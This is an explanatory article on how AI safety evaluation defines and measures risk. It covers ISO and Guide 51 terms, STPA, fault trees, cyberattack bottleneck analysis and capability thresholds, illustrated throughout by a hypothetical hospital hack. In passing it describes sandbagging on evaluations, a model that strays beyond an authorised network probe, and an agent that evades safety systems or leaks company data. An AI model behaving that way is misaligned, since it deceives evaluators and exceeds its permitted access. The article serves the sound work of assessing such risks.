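# How AI safety evaluation defines and measures risk: terms and methods

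## What risk, hazard and harm mean

AI safety evaluation means judging how much harm an artificial intelligence system might do and how likely that harm is. Most of it now concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that build these models test them before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests. The process normally ends in a decision to release a model, restrict it, keep it in-house, or add more protection before releasing it.

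Assessing risk from AI is a young practice. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. AI evaluators borrowed their vocabulary from engineers in nuclear power and aviation, who had already been assessing risk for decades, but they did not always keep the original meanings.

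AI safety tests mostly measure what a model can do, rather than measuring risk directly. The people who read the results want to know how much harm to expect. The older vocabulary of risk, hazard and harm is useful mainly because it distinguishes these two quantities.

One imaginary case can illustrate all the terms. A model can find flaws in software, and an attacker uses it to break into a hospital's network. The hospital's systems stop, doctors can no longer see records and test results, and patients come to harm.

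### Two definitions of risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a general standard for managing risk in organisations, ISO 31000, and a companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints unchanged in *Risk Management* (2022). The vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad, and the objectives can be whatever the organisation wants, such as profit, a launch date or the health of its staff. A company that might earn more than it planned faces risk in this sense.

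The other definition comes from product safety. ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, wrote ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", where harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition covers only bad outcomes and doesn't refer to anyone's objectives.

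Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model buys insurance against lawsuits from hospitals. ISO 31073 counts insurance as a way of sharing risk, and sharing as a form of risk treatment. The insurance reduces the developer's risk in the first sense. But patients are as likely to be harmed as before, so the risk in the second sense is unchanged. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its sequence of stages from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, on the ground that protecting life comes first in frontier AI. It does not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation, because neither reduces harm.

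Most AI safety work defines risk as Guide 51 does, whether or not it cites the guide. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier system is safe enough, uses the Guide 51 wording unchanged. One exception is Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which uses the ISO 31000 wording. The choice makes little practical difference there because every pathway in the paper ends in a concrete harm.

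The EU's AI Act also defines risk as Guide 51 does, differing by only a word or two, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. The Act does not define harm, but its closest equivalent, the definition of a "serious incident", is broader than anything in the guide. It covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A system that unlawfully discriminates can thus cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. Because the Act keeps the guide's definition of risk but covers more kinds of harm, a workable definition of harm for AI has to be similarly broad: injury or damage to people, property, institutions or the environment.

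### From hazard to harm

The remaining terms describe a chain, and the hospital case has something for every link.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model's ability to find exploitable flaws |
| Risk source | Anything that, alone or in combination, could give rise to risk | The same ability, but also the attacker and the hospital's outdated software |
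| Event | An occurrence, or a change in circumstances | The attacker gets in and the systems stop |
| Consequence | An outcome of the event that affects objectives | Postponed operations, lost income, injured patients |
| Harm | Injury or damage | The patients' injuries |
| Likelihood | The chance of something happening, however one measures it | The chance of such an attack in a given year |
| Safeguard | A measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm | Refusals by the model, identity checks on customers, offline backups at the hospital |
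| Inherent risk | Risk before any safeguards | The risk if anyone could use the model for anything |
| Residual risk | Risk that remains after safeguards | The risk with refusals, checks and backups in place |

ISO 31073 defines most of these terms but has no entry for harm, safeguard or inherent risk. Guide 51 covers harm, and Ziosi and colleagues describe inherent risk as the level of risk before mitigations. ISO's term for safeguards is "risk control", which is broader because it includes measures that only keep a risk at its current level. ISO notes that controls do not always work as intended and, more importantly, that residual risk can contain risk that nobody has identified. An assessor therefore cannot determine residual risk just by subtracting the known safeguards from the known dangers.

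In risk management, "likelihood" is an ordinary word for chance, and most writers use it interchangeably with "probability". Statisticians use it differently, to describe how well a set of parameters fits an outcome that has already occurred.

Guide 51 also breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the hospital, exposure depends on how many attackers can reach the model and how many hospitals run vulnerable software. The hazardous event is the break-in, and avoiding or limiting the harm depends on whether the wards can switch to paper. A test of the model's hacking skill gives some information about how likely a break-in is, but none about whether the wards could limit the harm.

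Writers on AI disagree about what counts as a "hazard". Chin applies the term to a model's capabilities because they are dual-use. The same biological knowledge, for example, can serve medical research or a weapon. Chin concedes that the line between hazards and other risk sources is somewhat subjective. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) works through an example in which the hazard is a language model's output, specifically text biased for or against certain groups. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, a band from one in a thousand to one in ten. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which is close to what Guide 51 separately calls a "hazardous event".

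The choice of what to call the hazard changes the reported probability of harm. Say an attack on the hospital has a 4% chance in a given year, and half of such attacks would injure patients. Someone who treats the attack as the hazard would report a 50% chance that it leads to harm. Someone who treats the model's capability as the hazard has to include the 4% chance of an attack, and would report 2%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentages will think one is wrong. Chin's usage, with the capability as the hazard, suits frontier models best, because developers test for the capability and it exists whether or not anyone misuses it.

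### Three questions

The simplest formal definition of a risk is more than forty years old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis consists of answers to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

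R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the flaw-finding model the set might look like this, with invented numbers and with scenarios that exclude one another, as the method requires.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Patients harmed | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's booking system fails | 0.1 | 1 | 0.121 |
| One hospital's systems stop for days | 0.02 | 20 | 0.021 |
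| A regional hospital network stops for weeks | 0.001 | 500 | 0.001 |

A common shortcut is to multiply each probability by its damage and add up the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a university teaching text, presents this expected value as one measure among several, with units such as euros per year. Here it comes to 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5, or one patient a year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shortcut misleading and argued that risk is probability *and* consequence, not probability *times* consequence. A model that injured exactly one patient every year would have the same expected value as the table but no chance of injuring five hundred. Plotting the last column against the number of patients gives what they called a risk curve, which they took to be the risk. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they ultimately represented risk as a family of curves.

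One objection is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics had raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, a large analysis of accidents at American nuclear plants, and Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the critics had a point. They proposed adding a scenario called "other" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet, which is much stronger evidence of a low probability for a type of reactor with decades of operation than for an AI model released last month.

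Kaplan and Garrick also responded to people who refuse to give probabilities because they lack data. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief, which can be calibrated against a frequency. For example, someone about to draw blindfolded from a basket of a thousand numbered coupons has a certain confidence that the number will be 632 or lower, and a probability of 0.632 means that degree of confidence. Any probability given for an attack that has never occurred has to be of this kind. Risk is therefore relative to what the assessor knows. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who, not knowing there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox, would have said that reaching in for his letters was no risk at all.

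### One hazard, several risks

The same paper contains the standard illustration of the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat and for the *Queen Elizabeth*, but the risk of crossing it is great in the rowboat and small in the liner. Kaplan and Garrick express risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. Formally, they define a hazard as the set of triplets without the probabilities.

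Like the choice of ship, access to a model changes the risk but not the hazard, because the model stays the same. If the developer keeps the flaw-finding model on a sealed internal network, the scenarios in the table are still conceivable and would be just as bad for the patients, but an attacker would first have to steal the model. If that makes each scenario a hundred times less likely, the expected harm falls from one patient a year to one a century. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, it can no longer refuse customers or close accounts, and the scenarios become more likely.

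Wider access can also lower the risk, because the hospital's own technicians might use the model to find the flaws first and repair them. Even a warning helps. Kaplan and Garrick counted awareness alone as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is in less danger from it. Whether broad release raises or lowers the risk to hospitals depends on whether attackers or technicians act faster, which tests of the model alone cannot determine.

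AI evaluators have added three terms to deal with such cases. Capability is what a model can do when it, or its user, tries. (ISO 31073 uses the word only in connection with an organisation's resources and knowledge.) Propensity is what a model tends to do without being pushed. Affordances are the tools, access and permissions that a model has in a given setting. The flaw-finding model has the same capability in a chat window as it does with an internet connection and an administrator's password, but its affordances are far greater in the second setting.

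The difference between capability and propensity also matters in testing. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They also define sandbagging, in which a model performs below its capabilities on an evaluation. A poor score may therefore reflect how the model tended to behave during the test rather than what it could have done.

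Whether skill, propensity or affordances matter most depends on who supplies the intent. In the hospital case, the attacker supplies it, and the model's propensity matters mainly in whether it complies or refuses. In a case without an attacker, a company asks the model to probe the company's own network, and the model continues into a connected hospital network. This takes the same skill, but the model's propensity and affordances now determine whether harm occurs.

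Safeguards can be grouped in a similar way. Cutting the internet connection removes an affordance, and training a model to refuse changes a propensity. Only removing the skill eliminates the hazard. Guide 51 recommends that designers try this first, before adding guards or instructions to users, because guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. In a general-purpose model, though, removing a dangerous skill can also mean losing a useful one. For example, the people defending hospitals want the same skill that makes the model dangerous to hospitals.

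### The stages of an assessment

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. Planning sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for judging a risk. For the flaw-finding model, this includes deciding that injuries to patients count and how much risk of injury is too much. Identification lists the hazards, events, existing controls and consequences. In analysis, the assessors gather evidence and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Evaluation compares that estimate with the criteria. Mitigation then reduces the risk until it is acceptable, which can mean repeating the process.

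In ISO 31073, risk assessment consists of identification, analysis and evaluation, but not the planning before or the mitigation after. Guide 51 divides it into only two parts, analysis and evaluation, because it counts hazard identification as part of analysis. Khlaaf criticises people in AI for confusing risk assessment, a systematic method for examining the risks of a system, with risk management, the continuous process by which an organisation handles all its risks. A company can have good risk management in general without ever having properly examined a given model.

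"Evaluation" is more confusing because risk managers and AI researchers use it differently. In risk management, risk evaluation means comparing an estimated risk with a limit, and it involves no testing. AI researchers use "model evaluation" to mean a test, such as giving the model a set of software flaws to find and counting how many it finds. Such a test belongs to risk analysis, one stage before risk evaluation, where it is one piece of evidence among several. "We evaluated the model's cyber risk" could therefore mean that a company estimated the probability and severity of attacks and compared the result with a limit, or that it ran a benchmark. "Capability evaluation" is a clearer name for the test.

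The two are harder to separate in frontier AI development. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly state their criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger set safeguards or decisions. Comparing a test score with such a threshold looks like risk evaluation and happens at the same step of the procedure, but it can be done without considering the probability or severity of harm.

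### Where the words get mixed up

Complaints about this vocabulary go back at least to March 2023, when Khlaaf observed that AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. "Threat" comes from security, which protects a system from its surroundings, whereas safety protects the surroundings from the system. The hospital attack is a security problem for the hospital and a safety problem for the model's developer, so the two will naturally use different words for it. Some of the confusion is older than AI and involves French as well as English. The 2013 entry for *risk* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, includes a note that French *risque* can also mean what English speakers call a hazard.

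The best-known complaint comes from Pownall and Kanayama (2025), who objected in *Risks vs. Harms* that the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had presented a taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. They had a stake in the matter, since the taxonomy came from AIAAIC, which Pownall founded and to which Kanayama contributes. Their other examples were a Microsoft taxonomy that listed "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that listed security breaches as harms, and a Google DeepMind paper that used "risk" and "harm" as synonyms.

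Pownall and Kanayama were right about the fail-safes under the Guide 51 definitions, because a missing fail-safe injures no one until something else goes wrong. But they define risks as negative impacts that will occur and harms as damage that has already occurred, which fits neither standard. A risk may never materialise, which is why its definition includes probability, and a harm can lie in the future. They also warn of misguided legislation and of companies that neglect present harms, but they name no law or company decision that depended on a mislabelled term.

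A wrong label in a risk taxonomy often makes no practical difference. If a catalogue lists security breaches as harms, for example, a hospital that reads it will still try to prevent them.

The difference between an event and a harm matters when someone counts harms. An analyst who enters the break-in as one harm and the resulting injuries as another has counted part of the damage twice. The difference can also matter legally. If the hospital notices the intruder and removes him before anything stops, there has been a hazardous event but no injury. Under the definitions the European Commission reproduces, there has probably been no "serious incident" either, and the Act's reporting duties depend on that term.

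The term "systemic risk" can mislead readers in a similar way. In the Act it means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities", and they note the difference. A developer that used their report's list of systemic risks to meet its duties under the Act would study labour markets and human autonomy but could leave out attacks on hospitals.

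The most serious confusion is between hazard and risk, because release decisions depend on the distinction. A developer that finds its model can break into hospital networks has found a hazard. If it reports this as a high risk, it may withhold the model from ten vetted security firms whose use of it would have made hospitals safer. A developer can just as easily make the opposite error by treating a slightly lower score on the same test as a lower risk. If the previous model stayed in-house and the new one is released to anyone who wants it, the risk to patients may well have risen. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the surrounding conditions, such as who the attackers are, so developers struggle to say how strong their safeguards need to be.

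## Finding hazards and tracing how they lead to harm

If assessors miss a hazard at the start, developers can't test a model for it, set a threshold for it or build a safeguard against it. ISO's guidelines call for a systematic search, but the leading AI companies have mostly described less systematic approaches. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions with experts and forecasting, but no systematic method.

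After finding a hazard, assessors have to work out the steps by which it could lead to harm. A description of those steps is called a risk model. A risk model can be useful without numbers, because developers who know the steps can see where a safeguard might interrupt them.

### Starting from a list

The easiest way to begin is to read about the dangers other people have already described. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects these in a public database at MIT. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 entries from 74 published taxonomies and frameworks. Many entries overlap, so there are fewer separate dangers than entries.

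The database sorts entries using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy records the type of risk, using seven domains that AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) divides into 24 subdomains. The attack on the hospital counts as human, intentional and post-deployment. If the model instead enters the hospital's network by accident while probing its own company's, the cause is an AI and the outcome is unintentional. The patients suffer the same injuries in both cases, but identity checks on customers would help only in the first.

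Sorting hazards also shows where one word covers more than one problem. A "privacy" risk can be a model leaking personal details from its training data, or a government using AI to watch people. A company that has tested only for leaks could tick "privacy" on a checklist without having considered surveillance.

The main danger of a list is that it looks complete. Koessler and Schuett, who reviewed risk assessment techniques for AI companies in 2023, warn that a taxonomy can mislead in this way when there are no data to check it against, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat the warning. The repository offers some evidence for this. Only 7% of its frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems, so an assessor who picked one framework at random would very probably have missed both. These percentages measure how many frameworks include a risk, which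 is a poor guide to how large the risk is.

Databases of past AI incidents have the advantage of recording real events, but they can't include accidents that haven't happened yet. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of these databases also depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract publicity over those that are most probable or severe.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

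Engineers have more methodical ways to search for hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they break a system into its parts and list in a table how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, what would follow and what controls exist. For example, a hospital's backup generator might fail to start because of a flat battery, leaving the wards dark, and the control might be a monthly test. *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of FMEA for industrial equipment.

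*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI. The failure modes it covers can originate in data, models, tools, people, organisations, attacks or governance, and a table links them to typical causes, observable signals and controls. If someone changes the documents that a model searches, errors can pass into its answers. An outside tool may stop responding, or staff may have no clear rule about whom to alert. Systems that act on their own can also fail at planning, or at communicating with each other when they work in groups.

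This works reasonably well for an AI product, which has parts, but it is harder to apply to the model at the product's centre. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a modern neural network cannot be divided into comparable components.

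A more basic difficulty is that the dangerous event may not be a failure. Chin distinguishes between risks from a model's incompetence, when it fails at something people want, and risks from its competence, when it succeeds at something they don't want. When the flaw-finding model finds a way into the hospital for an attacker, every part of it has worked. An analyst could list "complies with a harmful request" as a failure of the model's training to refuse, but would first have to think of the request.

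### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not anything has broken. The aviation, rail and car industries already use it. Mylius divides the procedure into four stages, which the hospital case can illustrate.

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injured patients, and the hazards that could lead to them.
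2. They draw the control structure. This shows every controller (a person, team, program or AI agent), the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. One controller might be the developer's misuse team, which can suspend a customer's account.
3. They examine four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The team might fail to suspend the attacker, suspend the hospital's own technicians in the middle of a repair, act only after the break-in, or lift a suspension too early.
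4. They look for reasons why each of these could happen. Perhaps alerts arrive at the weekend and nobody reads them until Monday, or the team trusts an identity check that the attacker has fooled.

The output is a set of loss scenarios, each recorded with its related hazard and loss, which the developer can turn into safety requirements. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in Guide 51. It is a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. An attacker's unsupervised access to the model's hacking skill would be a hazard in this sense, but the skill alone would not.

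Mylius tried the method on an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, with the aim of preventing unauthorised loss of the company's intellectual property. An analyst looking only for broken parts would miss one of the scenarios, in which staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish a project.

That is a good illustration, but it is weak evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case that was never meant to be exhaustive, and concedes that another systematic method might have found the same factors. Somewhat better evidence comes from outside AI safety. Two Google engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of a service. Google says they found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

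The results of STPA also depend on the losses and hazards it starts with. Mylius took the eighteen hazards from an existing threat model. The six losses in the example are all the AI company's, although Mylius notes that a full analysis might add other people's losses. A thorough analysis that starts with the company's losses could still miss harm to hospital patients.

General-purpose models cause a further problem at the second stage, where analysts need to know who controls what. Thousands of businesses may build the same model into their products, each with its own staff and safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, its misuse team is no longer part of the control structure.

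The usual objection to such detailed analysis is that it takes too much effort. Mylius answers that analysts can start with one loss and reuse much of the work, and that language models could do some of it because the method divides the search into small, documented tasks. Lynch and colleagues found in 2024 that models could correctly generate over half of an FMEA's key content for industrial equipment. This saves time, but a specialist still has to find the errors and omissions.

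### Searching by aspects of the system

Wisakanto and colleagues replace the components of a system with its "aspects". PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* groups these into four categories:

- **Capabilities**, such as reasoning, autonomy and tool use.
- **Domain knowledge** that could enable harm, such as expertise in software or the life sciences.
- **Affordances**, including who has access to the system and at what speed and scale it runs.
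- **Impact domains**, where the harm ends up: individuals, society and the biosphere.

The taxonomy's five levels are, from top to bottom, categories, groups, aspects, clusters of hazards, and individual hazards. The first three categories contain "source aspects", where a danger begins, and the impact domains contain "terminal aspects", where it ends.

An assessor starts with a description of the model and its setting, then searches forward from the model and backward from possible harms. Searching forward from the flaw-finding model's knowledge of software leads to the break-in at the hospital. Searching backward from "bodily structure", the aspect that covers physical injury, leads there too, but it might also lead to a doctor who trusts the model's wrong answer about a dose. Someone who started from the hacking skill would probably have missed that danger, because it doesn't involve hacking.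 The search produces a set of hazards and the pathways that connect them to harm, and the assessors then estimate their likelihood and severity.

Including affordances fills a gap, because Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and cover access and deployment less systematically. But a taxonomy this broad takes a lot of work to use. It has eighteen terminal aspects, so even a dozen source aspects would give 216 pairs to consider, before considering combinations of sources. The online version covers only single aspects, with examples of clusters and individual hazards still to come. Assessors can use it to decide where to look, but they have to identify the hazards themselves.

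### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Once assessors have identified a hazard, they can use a diagram to show how it leads to harm. Safety engineers use three main kinds of diagram, all listed in IEC 31010, the international catalogue of risk assessment techniques.

A **fault tree** starts with a harm and works backward to its causes. For example, patients might be injured because the hospital's systems have stopped. This harm requires both that the systems have stopped and that the wards cannot work without them, so engineers join the two conditions with an AND gate. Any one of an attack, a faulty update or a power cut could stop the systems, so these causes go under an OR gate. A successful attack requires a flaw in the software AND someone able to exploit it. That ability can come from the attacker's own skill OR from the model. This last gate matters most to the developer, because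 removing the model stops only attackers who lack the skill and cannot get help elsewhere.

An **event tree** runs forward from a first event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Here the first event is an attacker asking the model for help breaking into the hospital.

| Does the model refuse? | Does the hospital stop the intruder in time? | Can the wards work on paper? | Outcome |
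|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | The attacker gets no help from the model |
| No | Yes | – | The systems keep running |
| No | No | Yes | Operations are late, but nobody is hurt |
| No | No | No | Patients come to harm |

Three of the four paths end without injury, but that count doesn't show how likely each path is. The table also makes the first path look safer than it is, because after a refusal the attacker can rephrase the request, try another model or carry on alone. A fuller tree would need a branch for each of these.

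A **bow-tie diagram** joins the other two around one central event, such as the intruder getting into the network. The event's causes are on the left and its consequences are on the right. Assessors mark safeguards on the lines that connect them to the event. Refusals, identity checks and software repairs go on the left because they prevent the break-in, while backups and paper records go on the right because they limit the harm it causes. The developer controls some of the safeguards on the left and almost none on the right.

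The old objection that nobody can list every scenario applies to all these diagrams. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that it is stronger for AI, because an AI system can fail in new ways that no diagram includes. Unlike a valve, an agent pursuing a goal might look for a way around the safety system. An analyst who drew the diagram before release would have to redraw it as the agent's behaviour became known.

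### Pathways and attack chains

Chin uses a simpler diagram, a flowchart that runs from hazard to event to consequence. In the pathway for cyber offence, a developer releases a model with hacking skills, a malicious actor uses it for an attack, and the attack damages critical infrastructure or disrupts supply chains. Developers can intervene early by limiting the model's skills. Others can strengthen defences before an attack or limit the damage after it.

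Chin draws five more of these pathways, for weapons of mass destruction, sudden and gradual loss of control over AI, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The hazards and remedies vary with the type of risk. In the environmental pathway, the hazard is data centres that use a lot of energy, which no test of a model's skills would reveal. In gradual loss of control, AI takes over so much work that people can no longer earn a living. The hazard is the AI's general competence, which customers want, so most of the remedies have to come later and from people other than the developer.

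Each risk also gets a profile on seven dimensions, including whether it is intentional and whether it develops linearly or through feedback. The profile can guide the choice of method, since Chin recommends traditional techniques for linear risks and methods like STPA for non-linear ones. Some of the labels are doubtful. Chin classes the reach of cyber offence as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved, but an attack on a hospital can also harm its patients. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each flowchart shows only one scenario.

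A pathway is more useful when we know which of its steps are hard. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for these bottlenecks in cyberattacks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They then divided attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, to find the hard steps.

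Their rule is numerical. If *cᵢ* is the cost of phase *i* and *C* the cost of the whole attack, the phase is a bottleneck when

*cᵢ* / *C* ≥ 0.10

A model that made such a phase free would therefore cut the cost of the attack by at least a tenth.

To estimate the costs, ten offensive security experts at Google studied thirteen major attacks, including the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. They estimated how many days a median-skilled Google expert would need to repeat each phase without AI, and what the equipment would cost. The researchers valued that time at a salary of $500,000 a year. Weaponisation, the preparation of the malicious code, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%.

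These estimates helped the team choose what to test. The team concluded that existing evaluations gave much attention to exploiting software flaws but often overlooked evading detection and keeping access to a network, where AI also showed potential. Drawing the chain before choosing the tests can reveal such gaps.

The 10% rule is less convincing as a guide to who could carry out an attack. A phase can be cheap for an expert at Google but impossible for a beginner, and a model might help the beginner most. The sample consists of notable attacks that did great damage, so it provides little evidence about the steps at which less successful attackers give up. It is also so small that including the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

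### Choosing which risks to track

Nobody can trace a chain from hazard to harm and build tests for every entry in a database of 1,725. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives five criteria for the risks the company will prepare for in advance. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The "net new" criterion excludes harm that people could already do just as well without the model.

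Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria and became Tracked Categories, with mature tests and safeguards. Five other areas, including sandbagging and nuclear and radiological capabilities, did not yet meet the criteria, so OpenAI called them Research Categories and continued to work on threat models and tests for them. OpenAI removed persuasion, which had been a tracked risk since 2023, from the framework.

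The announcement does not score each risk against each criterion. The following reconstruction shows how a large cyberattack could pass where persuasion fails.

| Criterion | Cyberattack on many hospitals at once | Mass political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. Attackers already take most of the steps | Yes. Influence operations already exist |
| Measurable | Yes. A model either gets into a test network or doesn't | Partly. Researchers can measure a changed opinion more easily than a changed election |
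| Severe | Yes, if enough hospitals stop together | Doubtful. The damage is mainly to institutions |
| Net new | Yes, if unskilled attackers could now do it | Doubtful. Propagandists reached millions of people before AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. Patients are in danger within hours | Mostly no. It works slowly, and opponents can reply |

Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026) quotes the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that harmed five hundred patients in one regional network would not meet that threshold. Cybersecurity still qualifies as a category because far larger attacks are plausible, and safeguards against those should protect the regional network too. Smaller harms from persuasion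 don't get this benefit because OpenAI does not track persuasion as a category.

### Risks that no framework owns

Maynard calls risks like persuasion "orphan risks". After comparing documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, Maynard identified four filters that decide which risks companies keep in the frameworks they write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. (Anthropic's model Fable 5 drafted an earlier version of the paper, which is a little awkward given that Anthropic is one of its subjects. Maynard spent three days rewriting it.)

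OpenAI still addressed persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and by continuing to investigate influence operations. Maynard acknowledges these measures but objects that they came without published thresholds or advance commitments, so outsiders could no longer follow how the company's thinking changed.

In May 2026, OpenAI included much of the same risk again under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document written to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime. The change was that regulators now influenced the list of risks. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

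There is still a good case for a short list. The companies' frameworks are built around a few "tripwires", capability thresholds for dangers that could do very great damage. Mylius, who otherwise argues for systematic coverage, accepts that when assessors already know of hazards that particularly concern them, safety work should focus on preventing those rather than covering everything. The last of OpenAI's criteria is also sound, because a company can watch an influence campaign, learn from it and respond, but it may not get a second attempt at preventing a pandemic.

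This argument supports selecting risks by severity and by whether anyone can repair the damage. It gives less support to selecting them by measurability, which depends as much on the tests available as on the danger. Gradual loss of control could be severe and irreversible but still fail the measurability criterion because nobody knows how to test a model for it. A risk that fails only this criterion ought to be researched, as risks in OpenAI's Research Categories are. OpenAI did not put persuasion in those categories, which makes it a good example for Maynard, although even a perfect test would not remove the doubts about its severity.

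Legal pressure does not determine how well a company manages a risk, either. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its other work. But keeping a risk on the public record takes much less work than building tests and safeguards for it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register, the document in which assessors record the risks they have identified, also state the scope, assumptions and methods of the search and track changes over time. Such a public register could have listed persuasion in 2025, with the reason for dropping it and the team that would handle it from then on.

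## Capability thresholds and what they trigger

After a company has chosen which dangers to track, it has to decide how dangerous a model must become before the company is required to act. This level, fixed in advance, is called a threshold. The action might be more testing, stronger safeguards, a narrower release or a pause in training. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without thresholds, companies may make safety decisions ad hoc and find it harder to weigh benefits against risks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so its reports are a good guide to what developers do, but not an independent judgement of it.

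### Compute, capability, outcome and risk

Developers and regulators use four kinds of threshold, which differ in what they measure and how early anyone can check them.

| Threshold | What it measures | When a developer can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The number of calculations used in training | Before training starts | Small or efficiently trained models with dangerous skills |
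| Capability | What the model can do in a dangerous field | As soon as there is a model to test | Attackers, access and defences |
| Outcome | Whether the model would make a particular disaster scenario possible | Before release, once the form of release is known | Scenarios that nobody wrote down |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | Before release, but only as a forecast | Little in principle, but the estimates are unreliable |

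Compute thresholds are the easiest to check. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and its developer knows both numbers before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, so the presumption would apply to this model.

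But compute indicates danger only as far as it predicts capability, and that prediction keeps changing as better training methods produce the same skills with less compute. A fixed limit can miss a small model that is very good at finding software flaws while evaluators spend their time on a larger, harmless one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter.

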